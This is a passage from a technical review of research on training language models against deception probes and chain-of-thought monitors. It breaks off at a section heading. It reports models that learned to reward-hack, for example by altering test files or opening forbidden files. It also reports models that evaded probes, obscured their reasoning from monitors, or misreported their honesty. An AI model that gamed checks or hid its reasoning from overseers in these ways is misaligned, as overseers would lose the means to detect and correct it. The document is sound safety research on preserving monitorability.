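When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on how fast the model improved. On one set of logic problems with a ratio of 0.95, all four runs recovered and ended 68–85% honest, because the models became good enough at honest work before bluffing displaced it. In a control, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. All four control runs collapsed.

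The same comparison can be made for a probe. Suppose honest work succeeds with probability p and earns 1, cheating always earns 1, and an alarm subtracts λ. If the probe catches a share t of cheating and never flags honest work, honesty pays better when

t > (1 − p)/λ

With λ = 1 and a success rate of 20%, the probe has to catch more than 80% of cheating. With a success rate of 49%, it has to catch more than 51%. Training can raise the success rate p by making the model more competent, but it can also lower the detection rate t by teaching the model to evade the probe, so a probe that catches enough cheating at the start of a run may not catch enough by the end.

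Wong and colleagues tested problem sets with these two starting success rates. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard set, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. Cheating also appeared about 70 steps later on the easy problems. Runs with a probe penalty followed the same trend, so choosing problems that the model can solve is one way to make a probe safer to train on. This is less useful to companies that want to teach models to solve problems they can't solve yet.

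Gupta and Jenner's *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) tests the extreme case, in which training did not reward honest behaviour at all. The models learned to evade some of the probes.

Larger rewards for honesty don't help indefinitely. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3, both of their code models began labelling about half of all correct programs as buggy. A large penalty on apparent deception could have a similar effect, such as making a model report faults that its answer doesn't have.

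### Passing the gradient through an updated probe

The experiments described so far put the detector's output in the reward or in the labels. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) instead put it in the loss. When the probes stayed fixed, the probe loss fell to zero while the models kept complying with harmful requests, as critics would expect.

The outcome changed when the researchers updated the probes after every training step. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a group of linear probes. Its general abilities stayed about the same. New linear probes fitted to the trained models detected dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98–0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original model.

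This is evidence against Neel Nanda's guess that repeated refitting would leave a concept hard for any probe to find. It isn't conclusive, because the AUC figures come from held-out examples of the same data the probes were fitted to. They show that the model still represents the difference between those honest and dishonest answers. A probe might do worse on the lies the trained model still tells, which are the ones an overseer needs to catch.

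The model also could not earn any task reward by lying, and a KL penalty kept it near its original behaviour. Honest answers may therefore have been the easiest way to satisfy a probe that kept changing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models in a setting where cheating did earn reward, and found that periodically refitting the probe used in the reward made little difference to how often training produced honest models.

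Answers that satisfied the probe also weren't always good. In the experiments on harmful requests, the models explicitly refused at most 1% of the time. They often gave garbled text or changed the subject, and one answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. In the honesty experiments, by contrast, the model's answers remained coherent.

### Comparing the penalties

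The table compares the studies in which a detector's output affected the reward or the labels.

| Study | Detector | KL penalty | Honest alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taufeeque and colleagues | General deception probe | Varied | Simple functions | Honest when the KL and probe penalties were high |
| Cundy and Gleave | Caught from about half to nearly all lies | Varied | Always available, but paid less than an undetected lie | GRPO: over 85% lies with weak detectors, mostly honest above 90% detection. DPO: under 25% lies |
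| *Steering RL Training* | Probe for this type of cheating, 80% accurate in training | Not compared | About 20% of attempts succeeded at first | No cheating in three penalty runs |
| Wong and colleagues | Probe fitted to other tasks | Not compared | About 20% of attempts succeeded at first | Most of ten runs cheated |
| Jiang and colleagues | Probe for attempted cheating, AUC about 0.98 | Strong and very weak | 27–32% honest passes with a strong penalty | 1–5% of passing solutions cheated with a strong penalty |

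Probes worked best when they were fitted to the misbehaviour that training was likely to produce. In Wong and colleagues' biography-writing experiment, where the model could get a higher reward by inventing facts, the probe detected 68% of the inventions in the data it was fitted to but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Even with an improved training setup, the probe reduced inventions by only 9 percentage points. In a medical task, the improved setup reduced how often the model agreed with patients' wrong diagnoses to the rate of a model trained without the incentive to agree.

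The evidence on the KL penalty is less consistent. The penalty was important for Taufeeque and colleagues and for Cundy and Gleave's weaker detectors, but Jiang and colleagues hardly needed it. In their experiments, a strong probe penalty and a short training run may have had the same effect as a KL penalty. To test this, researchers would have to vary both penalties in one environment and train for much longer.

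### Larger models and unfamiliar misbehaviour

Wong and colleagues worked with a model of 4 billion parameters, and neither Jiang and colleagues nor Cundy and Gleave trained one larger than 8 billion. Frontier models are far larger, and it isn't clear how size would change the results. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend in lying between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Their detector improved with size, from an AUC of 0.981 at 1 billion to 0.995 on a 70-billion-parameter model that they didn't train. But they expect larger models to need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses, so the same miss rate would be more dangerous in a larger model.

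Another gap is that *Steering RL Training* and Wong and colleagues turned off the chain of thought, so the model could not work through a problem before writing its answer. Written reasoning could make honest solutions easier to find, but it could also give a model more ways to affect the activations that a probe scores.

The tasks were mostly short, and the researchers could check the answers. They could tell when a function returned a constant, a test file had changed or an answer contradicted the facts in the prompt, so they could fit probes to that misbehaviour and measure how much of it remained. An agent that works for days on a software project can cheat in ways that nobody listed beforehand, and a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to deceive may not misbehave during training. None of these experiments measures how a probe penalty affects either kind of misbehaviour.

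## Experiments that use probes to teach or steer

Penalizing a model for setting off a probe discourages an answer but doesn't show the model a better one. Other experiments use probes to grade a model's attempts to repair its own mistakes, or use the directions behind probes to control what a model learns from its data. These methods change how much a model could gain by evading a probe, and in some cases it would gain nothing.

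### Grading a model's corrections

Language models often state false things confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Reinforcement learning could discourage this, but an expert or a second model with web search would have to check every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire replaced most of this checking with probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google.

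They started with about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemma answered them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, picked out the checkable claims and labelled each one as supported or hallucinated. It also graded Gemma's attempts to repair false claims. The researchers then fitted four probes to reproduce Gemini's judgements from Gemma's activations. Training uses them as follows:

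1. A localisation probe goes through an answer token by token and marks where each factual claim begins and ends.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high, the model receives a separate prompt about the claim. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a response.
4. A reward probe grades the response. Retractions and corrections each have their own probe, and the grade goes into the reward.

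Suppose the model dates a treaty to 1658 when the right year is 1648. A good retraction warns the reader that the date is unreliable, while a good correction supplies 1648. Retracting is easier because the model doesn't need to know the right year. To stop it from retracting everything, the researchers adjusted the reward during training to aim for 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

### What the frozen copy prevents

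The reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the same sentence in the same context always gets the same score. The model being trained therefore can't raise its reward by obfuscating its activations, only by changing what it writes.

The model's new text may be no truer than what it replaces. The model could find a vague or garbled sentence that happens to produce activations in the copy like those for a successful correction. That would be an obfuscated policy, and freezing the copy doesn't prevent it.

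For this reason, Prasad and colleagues multiply the probe's score by two others, one for legibility and one for substance (whether the response is on topic). The original Gemma assigns both of these scores by judging the text. A garbled response that scores 0.9 on the probe but 0.1 for legibility earns a reward of at most 0.09, while a clear and relevant response with a probe score of 0.7 can earn up to 0.7.

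These checks remove the incentive to write nonsense, but a fluent, relevant and false correction passes both, so only the correction probe can catch it. The judge is also the model whose activations the probe uses, so a sentence that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other.

### Where the 58% comes from

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. This figure includes the effect of the probes, which were still running during the test. For each claim they flagged, the trained model wrote 32 possible responses and the reward probes helped choose one.

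Of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, about 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims to begin with. Another 35 disappeared because the system inserted corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it. An early correction prevents later claims that would have built on the mistake, and may also make the model more careful. A further 12.5 or so are the net number of false claims that the model directly corrected or retracted.

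Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on training. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a web article about the paper, reports that inserting the original Gemma's corrections into its answers gave a 24.9% reduction through this effect on later text. A developer who trained the model and then switched off the probes would keep only the 10%.

The system caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled 42%, so it corrected or retracted only about a third of all its hallucinations (0.56 × 0.58 ≈ 0.32).

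The side effects were small. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, with the largest drop being two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Repeated or severe corrections occasionally made the rest of an answer degenerate.

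Gemini both labelled the examples for the probes and graded the final answers, which weakens the evaluation. If Gemini wrongly accepts some kind of false claim, the probes may learn the same error and the evaluation won't reveal it. The researchers audited labels by hand to look for such errors.

### What the method costs

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. Goodfire's web article puts the cost of the rewards lower, at roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps. Either way the saving is large, although fitting the probes also required labels from Gemini.

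Using the probes to select from 256 candidate responses also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's written ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations evidently contain information about which responses are good that its written ratings don't express. This directly supports the claim that a model's internals can provide a training signal that its outputs don't.

Goodfire reproduced the method in July 2026 on its Silico platform. *Thinking in Silico*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes Silico as a research agent that the company built for itself and now sells for $1,000 a month. The reproduction suggests that the method doesn't depend on one specially built research system, but it isn't independent evidence, because Goodfire did it on its own product. If customers start using probe rewards too, knowing which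 parts of the method keep a probe usable will become more important.

### Whether the probes still worked afterwards

Prasad and colleagues tested this by running the reward probes on the trained model's own activations. Selecting responses this way worked as well as using the frozen copy, though they compared the two in only one training run. Tom McGrath writes in an essay for Goodfire that the method kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

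Goodfire goes beyond the evidence when it concludes in its web article that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the model, so the model could not earn any reward by changing its representations, and the experiment didn't test how easy that would have been. It did show that these probes stayed usable despite ordinary drift. This was not guaranteed, since Taufeeque and colleagues had seen general deception probes fail after training that involved no probe.

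*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), the Goodfire paper mentioned earlier, compares the options directly. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic puzzles in which it could cheat by opening a forbidden file. Ordinary training raised the share of attempts in which it cheated from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Adding a penalty based on a score for cheating, computed from internal representations, nearly eliminated the cheating. This held whether the score came from the model being trained or a frozen one, and whether or not gradients passed through it.

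When gradients passed through the score, the original probe's accuracy on a balanced test fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance. With the other methods, it fell only to 87–90%. A new linear probe reached 97–98% in every case.

The models trained with a frozen scorer also solved more chess puzzles honestly than the others (71% against 48–60%), although none had trained on chess. But the frozen scorer was a different, larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, so its size may explain the advantage.

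Fel and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on harmful requests, using two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and an internal score as the whole reward, apart from a KL penalty. When the score came from the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, harmfulness on a standard benchmark fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. After training, the original probe still detected harmful answers with an AUC of 0.84–0.85, compared with 0.87 before. Scoring the trained model's own activations instead gave almost identical results.

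When gradients passed through the probe, its AUC fell to 0.64 on one model and 0.52 on the other. In these runs, the probe kept its AUC mainly because gradients did not pass through it, and freezing the scorer added little. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, which introduced the version with gradients, had found that the concept itself remained readable, since newly fitted linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85–0.90.

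After long training with the frozen scorer, the models wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored low on harmfulness but were useless as answers. Freezing the scorer can't prevent this kind of failure. Even the best checkpoints with this scorer refused 14–20% of safe requests. Fel and colleagues ran each setting only once, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

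### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes an unwanted concept's directions from the activations instead of scoring them. For a single direction v of length 1, the activations h become

h − (h·v)v

Gradients can't pass along the removed direction either, and developers stop removing it after training.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several others in nine experiments. Each used training data that showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one, the data was reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming generally malicious. On average, other methods offered a better balance between suppressing the unwanted trait and keeping the wanted one.

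Riché and colleagues also question tests based on emergent misalignment, in which the model should learn only the narrow fault. Any method that limits generalisation does well on these tests, even if it would also stop useful lessons from generalising. Their own results have wide margins of error, and they were promoting a competing method, so the ranking is tentative.

Ablation doesn't reward a model for evading a probe, but it can still push a concept into other directions. Fel and colleagues analysed this in a small linear network whose last layer predicts a target from activations with one concept removed. Just after the removal, the network's errors are correlated with the missing concept, so training starts to rebuild it in directions that the last layer already uses. The rebuilding begins at a rate of about

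‖Pw‖ · β

where w is the last layer's weights, P removes the concept's direction, ‖Pw‖ is the length of what remains of those weights, and β measures how much the concept helps to predict the target once the other features are taken into account. If β is zero, training doesn't rebuild the concept. This gives a more exact form of Nanda's point about the easiest path: ablation is stable when the model can fit the data just as well without the concept.

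Repeatedly finding the direction again and removing it can make a concept harder to detect without stopping the network from using it. Fel and colleagues tested this in another small network, varying the interval between removals. With 20 or more training steps between removals, the concept kept returning in a form that a linear probe could detect. With 10 or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a small non-linear probe could still recover the concept almost perfectly. The network was also still using the concept, since its accuracy was about 80% and the best possible without the concept was 65%. This partly supports Nanda's guess that repeated refitting makes concepts harder to find, although here a slightly more powerful probe could still find the concept.

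A similar thing happened in an image classifier after the researchers removed the linear signal for a picture's background at a middle layer. Linear probes at that layer did little better than chance, but within two layers the network had turned the remaining information back into a form that linear probes could detect. A developer who checked only the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the information about the background was gone.

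### Supplying a concept during training

Preventative steering, which Goodfire used against pirate talk, supplies the unwanted trait during training instead of removing it. Anthropic introduced the method in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can obtain such a vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. They take the difference between the average activations with and without the trait.

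*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) calls the idea "explaining away" a concept. It uses the formula from the worked example on KL penalties, in which training multiplies an answer's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the reward would multiply the odds of a cheerful answer by four. If the steering vector already multiplies them by four, the weights don't need to change, and the odds return to their original level when developers remove the vector.

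How much the weights learn depends on the strength of the vector. If the vector doubles the odds, the weights have to supply the other factor of two. If it multiplies them by eight, training pushes the weights in the opposite direction, and the finished model has half the original odds of giving a cheerful answer. Ablation supplies none of the factor of four, so the weights still have to learn all of it if the model can represent cheerfulness another way.

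Preventative steering thus creates no training pressure to evade a probe, provided the vector captures the trait and has about the right strength. The model can still learn a related trait that the vector doesn't cover, as it would in ordinary training.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B by rewriting 5% of its training examples to teach traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. Steering greatly reduced these traits, though some more than others. Riché and colleagues found that preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best results among the established methods. Inoculation prompting requires a prompt that gets the model to show the unwanted trait, and steering worked in two of three cases where prompting could not do this. Across all the methods, the model often learned less of the wanted trait when the unwanted one was suppressed more strongly.

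Fel and colleagues studied a harder case, in which preference training made the model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. An AI judge rated less than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, so there was little to filter out. Filtering, inoculation prompting and a penalty in the reward did no better than training with smaller steps. Preventative steering was moderately successful.

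The most successful method penalised the model for relying on its representation of sycophancy. Let g be the gradient of the model's preference between two answers with respect to its activations h, and v the direction for sycophancy. The penalty is proportional to

((g·v)(h·v))²

If g·v is 2 and h·v is 0.5, the expression equals 1. The model can reduce it to zero by ceasing to use the direction, which makes g·v zero, or by ceasing to represent anything along it, which makes h·v zero. Only the second change would stop the original probe from working. In the sycophancy experiment, that probe's AUC fell only from 0.98 to 0.93, and a new linear probe separated the examples perfectly.

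In the image classifier, by contrast, the same penalty at the last layer led the network to erase the background, and even non-linear probes could no longer detect it. With a penalty on (g·v)² alone, the original probe's AUC stayed near 1. This version seems more promising for overseers because the network can satisfy it while still representing the concept in a form that probes can read.

Most of this evidence comes from training on fixed examples. *Steering RL Training* notes that researchers know less about how ablation and preventative steering work in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. Steering a model towards cheating could make it cheat more often during training, leaving fewer honest answers to reinforce. Riché and colleagues mention that inoculation prompts can have this effect.

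### Why hallucination is an easier case than deception

Critics of training on probes expect hidden misbehaviour to spread when it gets more reward than honest behaviour. The hallucination experiment had no separate task reward for sounding confident, so the model gained nothing when a false claim survived. The model could also always respond honestly, because it could retract a claim without knowing the truth. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that evading the probe was harder here than learning the intended behaviour, and that further training might change this.

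The researchers could also check the results by searching the web, which still works if a probe fails. Overseers have no comparable way to check whether a model intends to deceive them.

The arithmetic puzzles come closer to the critics' case, since cheating did earn the full reward. But the puzzles also had an easy honest solution, because the target was always the lowest number in a range given in the prompt. Once a model discovered this, it could earn the same reward without cheating, and the penalised models solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. According to Booth, the models in these experiments were also only about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

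A harder test would combine the hallucination probes with a reward from users who prefer confident answers. False claims that the probes missed would then receive a higher reward than honest retractions, and researchers could still use web searches to count the false claims that remained.

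## What is left for those who oversee language models

Developers can't look up whether a model intends to deceive, so those who train on a deception probe depend on whichever other detectors still work afterwards. Supporters of this training expect several to keep working, but critics doubt that developers could tell which ones do.

### What has to stay out of training

In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes that developers hold back at least one test, ideally several and preferably including the chain of thought, and never train on them or on anything "remotely similar". Developers can then make a decent case that the model hasn't learned to fool those tests.

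*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a July 2026 post by a researcher at Aether, an AI safety group, treats this rule as the real red line. It accepts some training on internals, and the cases it defends meet most or all of these conditions:

- The probe's score enters the reward, and no gradient passes through the probe.
- The model can easily find an honest way to earn the reward.
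- Something makes evasion costly, such as strong KL and probe penalties, or a frozen copy of the model combined with checks on the text.
- Measures that are uncorrelated with the probe remain available for validation.

Only the uncorrelated measures help a developer whose other precautions have failed.

How Kokotajlo's rule applies depends on what counts as similar. Suppose developers penalise a linear probe's score during training and afterwards fit a new linear probe to the same kind of examples. On a strict reading of the rule, the new probe is too similar to the old one to serve as the test. But *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* predicts that it will work fairly well, and in most of the experiments described so far it did. However, those experiments mostly tested new probes on examples like the ones they were fitted to, and such examples may not include whatever the model learned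 to hide.

### Two kinds of correlation

The Aether post distinguishes two ways detectors can be correlated. They can miss the same misbehaviour, or training against one can make the other worse as well.

Suppose two probes each miss 10 of 100 cheating answers. Developers penalise whatever the first probe flags until nearly all the remaining cheating is of the kind it misses. If the second probe catches nine of the ten answers the first one missed, it will still catch about 90% of the cheating after training. If it catches only two of them, it will catch only about 20%, even though it gives every answer the same score as before.

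Detectors degrade together partly because they share blind spots. Training may also change how the model's activations represent cheating, so that the second probe misses answers it used to catch. Measuring the overlap in blind spots before training does not predict this change.

A model can learn to evade a probe by changing both its activations and its wording. Gupta and Jenner rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not flag. When they ran identical text through the original and trained models, about 30% of the evasion remained, so changed activations accounted for that part and changed wording for the rest. Probes that combined evidence from a whole answer were much harder to evade than probes that scored single tokens. A held-out probe with a different design may therefore still work when a near-copy of the probe used in training would not.

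Before training, developers can estimate how often two detectors miss the same cases by testing one on the cases the other misses, but an accurate detector misses few. If the first detector misses ten cases and the second catches nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the second's true recall on such cases runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. A useful estimate might take hundreds of missed cases, and so thousands of labelled examples of cheating.

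To find out whether detectors degrade together, researchers have to train against one and test the others. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) does this with a small model, Gemma-3-1B, training it against one group of probes and testing a second, independently fitted group. In Jiang and colleagues' control experiment, an activation probe still worked after they trained the model against a text-based classifier.

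Kokotajlo's preferred arrangement needs evidence about whether a chain-of-thought monitor still works after a model is trained on a probe. The experiments by Wong and colleagues can't provide it because their model wrote no chain of thought.

### Frozen and refitted probes

In the exchange with Neel Nanda about refitting, mentioned in the first section, the commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguished three possible results of training on a probe:

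- The model improves without changing how it represents the concept.
- The representation changes, but a refitted probe can read it.
- The representation changes so much that refitting no longer helps.

Training on a probe always carries some risk that the model's representation will become unreadable. The commenter saw no reason for that risk to grow after a successful refit, because a representation that has shifted in a way linear probes can follow will probably shift in a similar way again.

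This is compatible with Nanda's reply that the pressure against readable representations accumulates. If each refit carried an independent 2% risk of making the concept unreadable, the chance of that happening at least once in 50 refits would be 64%, even though the risk per refit never grew. The true risk per refit could be far lower, and it should fall once the model behaves honestly, since the probe then has little left to penalise.

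The same commenter suggested updating the probe constantly and passing the gradient through it, hoping that this would put less pressure on the model to change its representation. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* did essentially this, and new linear probes worked well on the trained models. But in the small network that Fel and colleagues studied, removing a concept at short intervals hid it from linear probes, although a non-linear probe could still recover it.

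Taufeeque and colleagues periodically refitted a probe used in the reward, and this made little difference to which kinds of policy the models learned. Refitting therefore looks less dangerous in that setting, but also less useful. The result doesn't settle Nanda's question, because they measured the models' policies, and a policy gradient puts no direct pressure on representations. Until someone finds a clear benefit, developers who use a probe in the reward have little reason to refit it. If they keep it frozen, they also have less reason to doubt the new probes they fit afterwards.

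### Where the warning came from

The fear of training on probes comes largely from an experiment on the chain of thought. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger model for cheating during a frontier training run. The model had found two ways to pass programming tests without doing the work, both easy to identify afterwards with a text search. GPT-4o caught 60% of these cases when given only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given its chain of thought.

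The researchers then trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and rewarded it only if it passed the tests without triggering a monitor that read its chain of thought. This model solved more problems honestly and cheated less than a model trained without the monitor. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall dropped to almost zero. On the model trained without it, the monitor's recall rose to nearly 100%, because that model discussed its cheating openly.

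Baker and colleagues also tried using the monitor as a filter. They sampled up to 32 answers to a problem and took the first one that passed. Early in training, the model trained against the monitor did better even with this filter, giving more honest solutions than the model never trained against it, and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through, cheating answers began to pass the filter much more often for the model trained against the monitor, while they remained rare for the other. Halfway through training, the model never trained against the monitor often produced no answer that passed in 32 tries.

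That failure is useful to an overseer, because developers know they have a problem when every answer triggers the monitor. The model trained against the monitor, by contrast, nearly always gave them something that looked acceptable. Baker and colleagues could still detect its cheating because they had built the tasks so that software could check for it. Developers could stop training before the hiding began if they had such a measure for every task. Where they don't, Baker and colleagues recommend accepting a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat weaker or more expensive model, to keep the model's reasoning informative.

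The experiment is weaker evidence about probes because the monitor did not see the model's actions, which made hiding easy, and because a model can change its chain of thought without changing what it does. Still, the monitor's verdict affected training only through the reward, so the result shows that a detector is not safe merely because no gradient passes through it.

### When pressure on the reasoning does harm

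In *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, Kaufmann and colleagues draw a distinction that helps to predict this kind of damage. They predict that rewarding the reasoning will make it more informative if that reward is aligned with the reward for the output, leave it unchanged if the two are orthogonal (unrelated), and cause the harm described earlier if they conflict.

When cheating passes the tests, a penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with the reward for passing, since a model can collect the full reward only by cheating without mentioning it. A bonus for reasoning in plain English conflicts less with that reward, because the model can reason in plain English whether it cheats or not. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore suggests that developers might safely reward legible reasoning even if they shouldn't penalise signs of reward hacking.

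Kokotajlo reached a similar view from the OpenAI experiment. He thinks rewarding only good reasoning is probably fairly safe but won't produce the most capable models. Rewarding only outcomes leads to a lot of cheating, which developers can at least see in the chain of thought. He would avoid mixing the two.

Timing may also affect whether rewards conflict. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* speculates that alternating between two rewards from one batch of examples to the next is enough to create a conflict. If training on one reward ends before training on the other begins, the model may overwrite what it learned earlier instead of learning to satisfy both.

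The same classification seems to fit probes. No other reward competed with the probe in Goodfire's hallucination experiment, whereas in the programming experiments the probe conflicted with the task reward for cheating. Developers could try to avoid this conflict by training on a deception probe in a separate stage where deception earns no reward, but later training on tasks that reward cheating might undo the improvement.

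### How output rewards reach the reasoning

Keeping the chain of thought away from every judge does not fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways in which a monitor that sees only outputs can still affect the reasoning. The first, mentioned earlier, is that a habit of producing safe-looking outputs may generalise to the reasoning, and the second follows from how policy gradients work.

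A response consists of reasoning c followed by an output o. Its log probability is the sum of two parts:

log π(c, o | x) = log π(c | x) + log π(o | x, c)

The reward multiplies the gradient of the whole sum, even if the judge had access only to o, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before outputs that score well. Suppose the output monitor flags 80% of the outputs that follow open plans to cheat, but only 40% of those that follow bland reasoning. Bland reasoning then leads to a penalty half as often, so training makes it more common, although many of the outputs that follow it may still involve cheating.

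The paper also introduces two countermeasures, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training. Developers can therefore reduce this spillover, but they can't rule it out just because a judge never saw the reasoning.

Probe rewards also put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Even if the probe scores only activations from the final output, the policy gradient reinforces the reasoning that came before a low score. The pressure is stronger if the probe scores activations from the reasoning itself.

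### Whether probes are safer to train on than reasoning

The Aether post argues that developers should prefer probes to chain-of-thought monitors as training signals, for two reasons. First, developers can hold back other probes, fitted to different data and at different layers, and can fit new ones after training. But if training against a chain-of-thought monitor moves a computation out of the text and into the activations, no other monitor of the text will find it. Second, people can read a chain of thought but not raw activations, so human auditors lose nothing if a probe is damaged.

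The argument about held-out probes is good, but its strength depends on how independent those probes are. Training them on different data and layers may help only a little if they all rely on the model representing cheating as deception. The general deception probes that Taufeeque and colleagues tested all failed together after ordinary training.

The argument about human readers leaves out the effect of a probe reward on the text. The post acknowledges this objection and replies that the evasive text seen so far is fairly easy to spot, such as rationalisations that present a hack as sound engineering. That is reassuring about those models, but longer training or a more capable model might produce subtler text. Because a probe reward also affects the text, developers should measure how informative the reasoning is before and after training.

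A stronger reason to train on probes first and protect the chain of thought is that today's standard architectures can't carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. A plan that needs many steps should therefore leave evidence in the text, while nothing similar guarantees that a particular probe will detect it. Reading the chain of thought also requires no labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and can expose kinds of cheating that nobody anticipated.

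A commenter on the Aether post considered the reverse arrangement, in which developers train on the chain of thought and rely on interpretability tools that are good enough and kept out of training. The commenter thought the real danger was training on every reliable method, which would leave none for oversight. Baker and colleagues describe the same fallback. If models learned to obscure their reasoning completely, overseers would have to rely on activations, text they could not fully trust, and better alignment methods. Developers who had also trained on their probes would then be worse off than if they had trained on only the probes or only the chain of thought.

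### What companies do now

Companies have so far relied very little on probes to judge whether a model is safe. In February 2026, Nanda wrote that Anthropic had only recently begun to mention interpretability in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and that he considered its uses there experimental. No important conclusion depended on them. He generally doubted that model internals were useful, with one exception for probes that detect misuse by customers. The Claude Mythos experiment on test awareness, described earlier, was inconclusive, which also fits his assessment.

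Developers would therefore lose little that they currently depend on if they spoiled a deception probe. They could lose much more if probes improve, or if new architectures let models reason at length without writing anything down.

The industry's written advice is mostly about the chain of thought. Besides advising against training reasoning to look nice, the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that companies publish evaluations of how well overseers can monitor their models' reasoning, and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long problems. It also recommends that companies consider monitorability when they choose algorithms and data, for example by rejecting a change that makes a model slightly more capable but much harder to follow. The forum adds that interpretability can't yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring. None of its four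 recommendations covers training on probes.

The forum also declines to recommend that companies publish raw chains of thought, because companies might then feel pressure to clean them up. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by another model. But if users see the summaries while choosing which answer they prefer, training on those choices can still put pressure on the reasoning. Penalties for long reasoning may also put pressure on it, by encouraging a model to do more of the work in its activations.

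The forum qualifies much of its advice with "all else equal" and allows that training on reasoning might turn out to be worth the loss of monitorability. The advice therefore wouldn't stop a company that had decided it was worth it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described hiding the chain of thought from the judges that reward safe behaviour. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites OpenAI's paper on deliberative alignment and a thread by Sam Bowman of Anthropic. A commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training doubted that hiding the reasoning is enough, because those versions had much less of the strange repetition found in the released model's reasoning. The commenter conceded that this doesn't prove the imitation stage of deliberative alignment caused the change. It does suggest that OpenAI was willing to release a model whose reasoning had become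 visibly harder to read.

Companies have also failed to keep the reasoning out of training when they meant to. Redwood Research describes three cases at Anthropic. The company seems not to have decided clearly whether to avoid training on Claude Opus 4's chain of thought. A technical error later exposed the reasoning in under 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. A separate error, the one mentioned earlier that affected Claude Mythos Preview, also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed it.

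OpenAI has also reported accidentally grading chains of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, and argues that outsiders should routinely check whether companies have adequate evidence for their claims about risk.

Redwood thinks Anthropic takes more care over the central parts of its safety plan, since Anthropic's risk report relied little on the chain of thought. The accidents are still a warning about held-out probes, because a probe stays held out only if each of the many teams building separate training tasks keeps the probe's score out of its rewards.

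Better checks can take little work. Redwood suggests that someone read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all examples contain reasoning that should be absent, the chance of seeing none in the sample is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check has only about a 1% chance of finding an error that affects 0.01% of examples. For rare errors, Redwood proposes an automatic test that changes the chain of thought, leaves the rest of the response alone and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty tasks would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

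Developers could test a held-out probe in the same way, by replacing its score with a random number and checking that every reward stays the same.

### What to record and hold back

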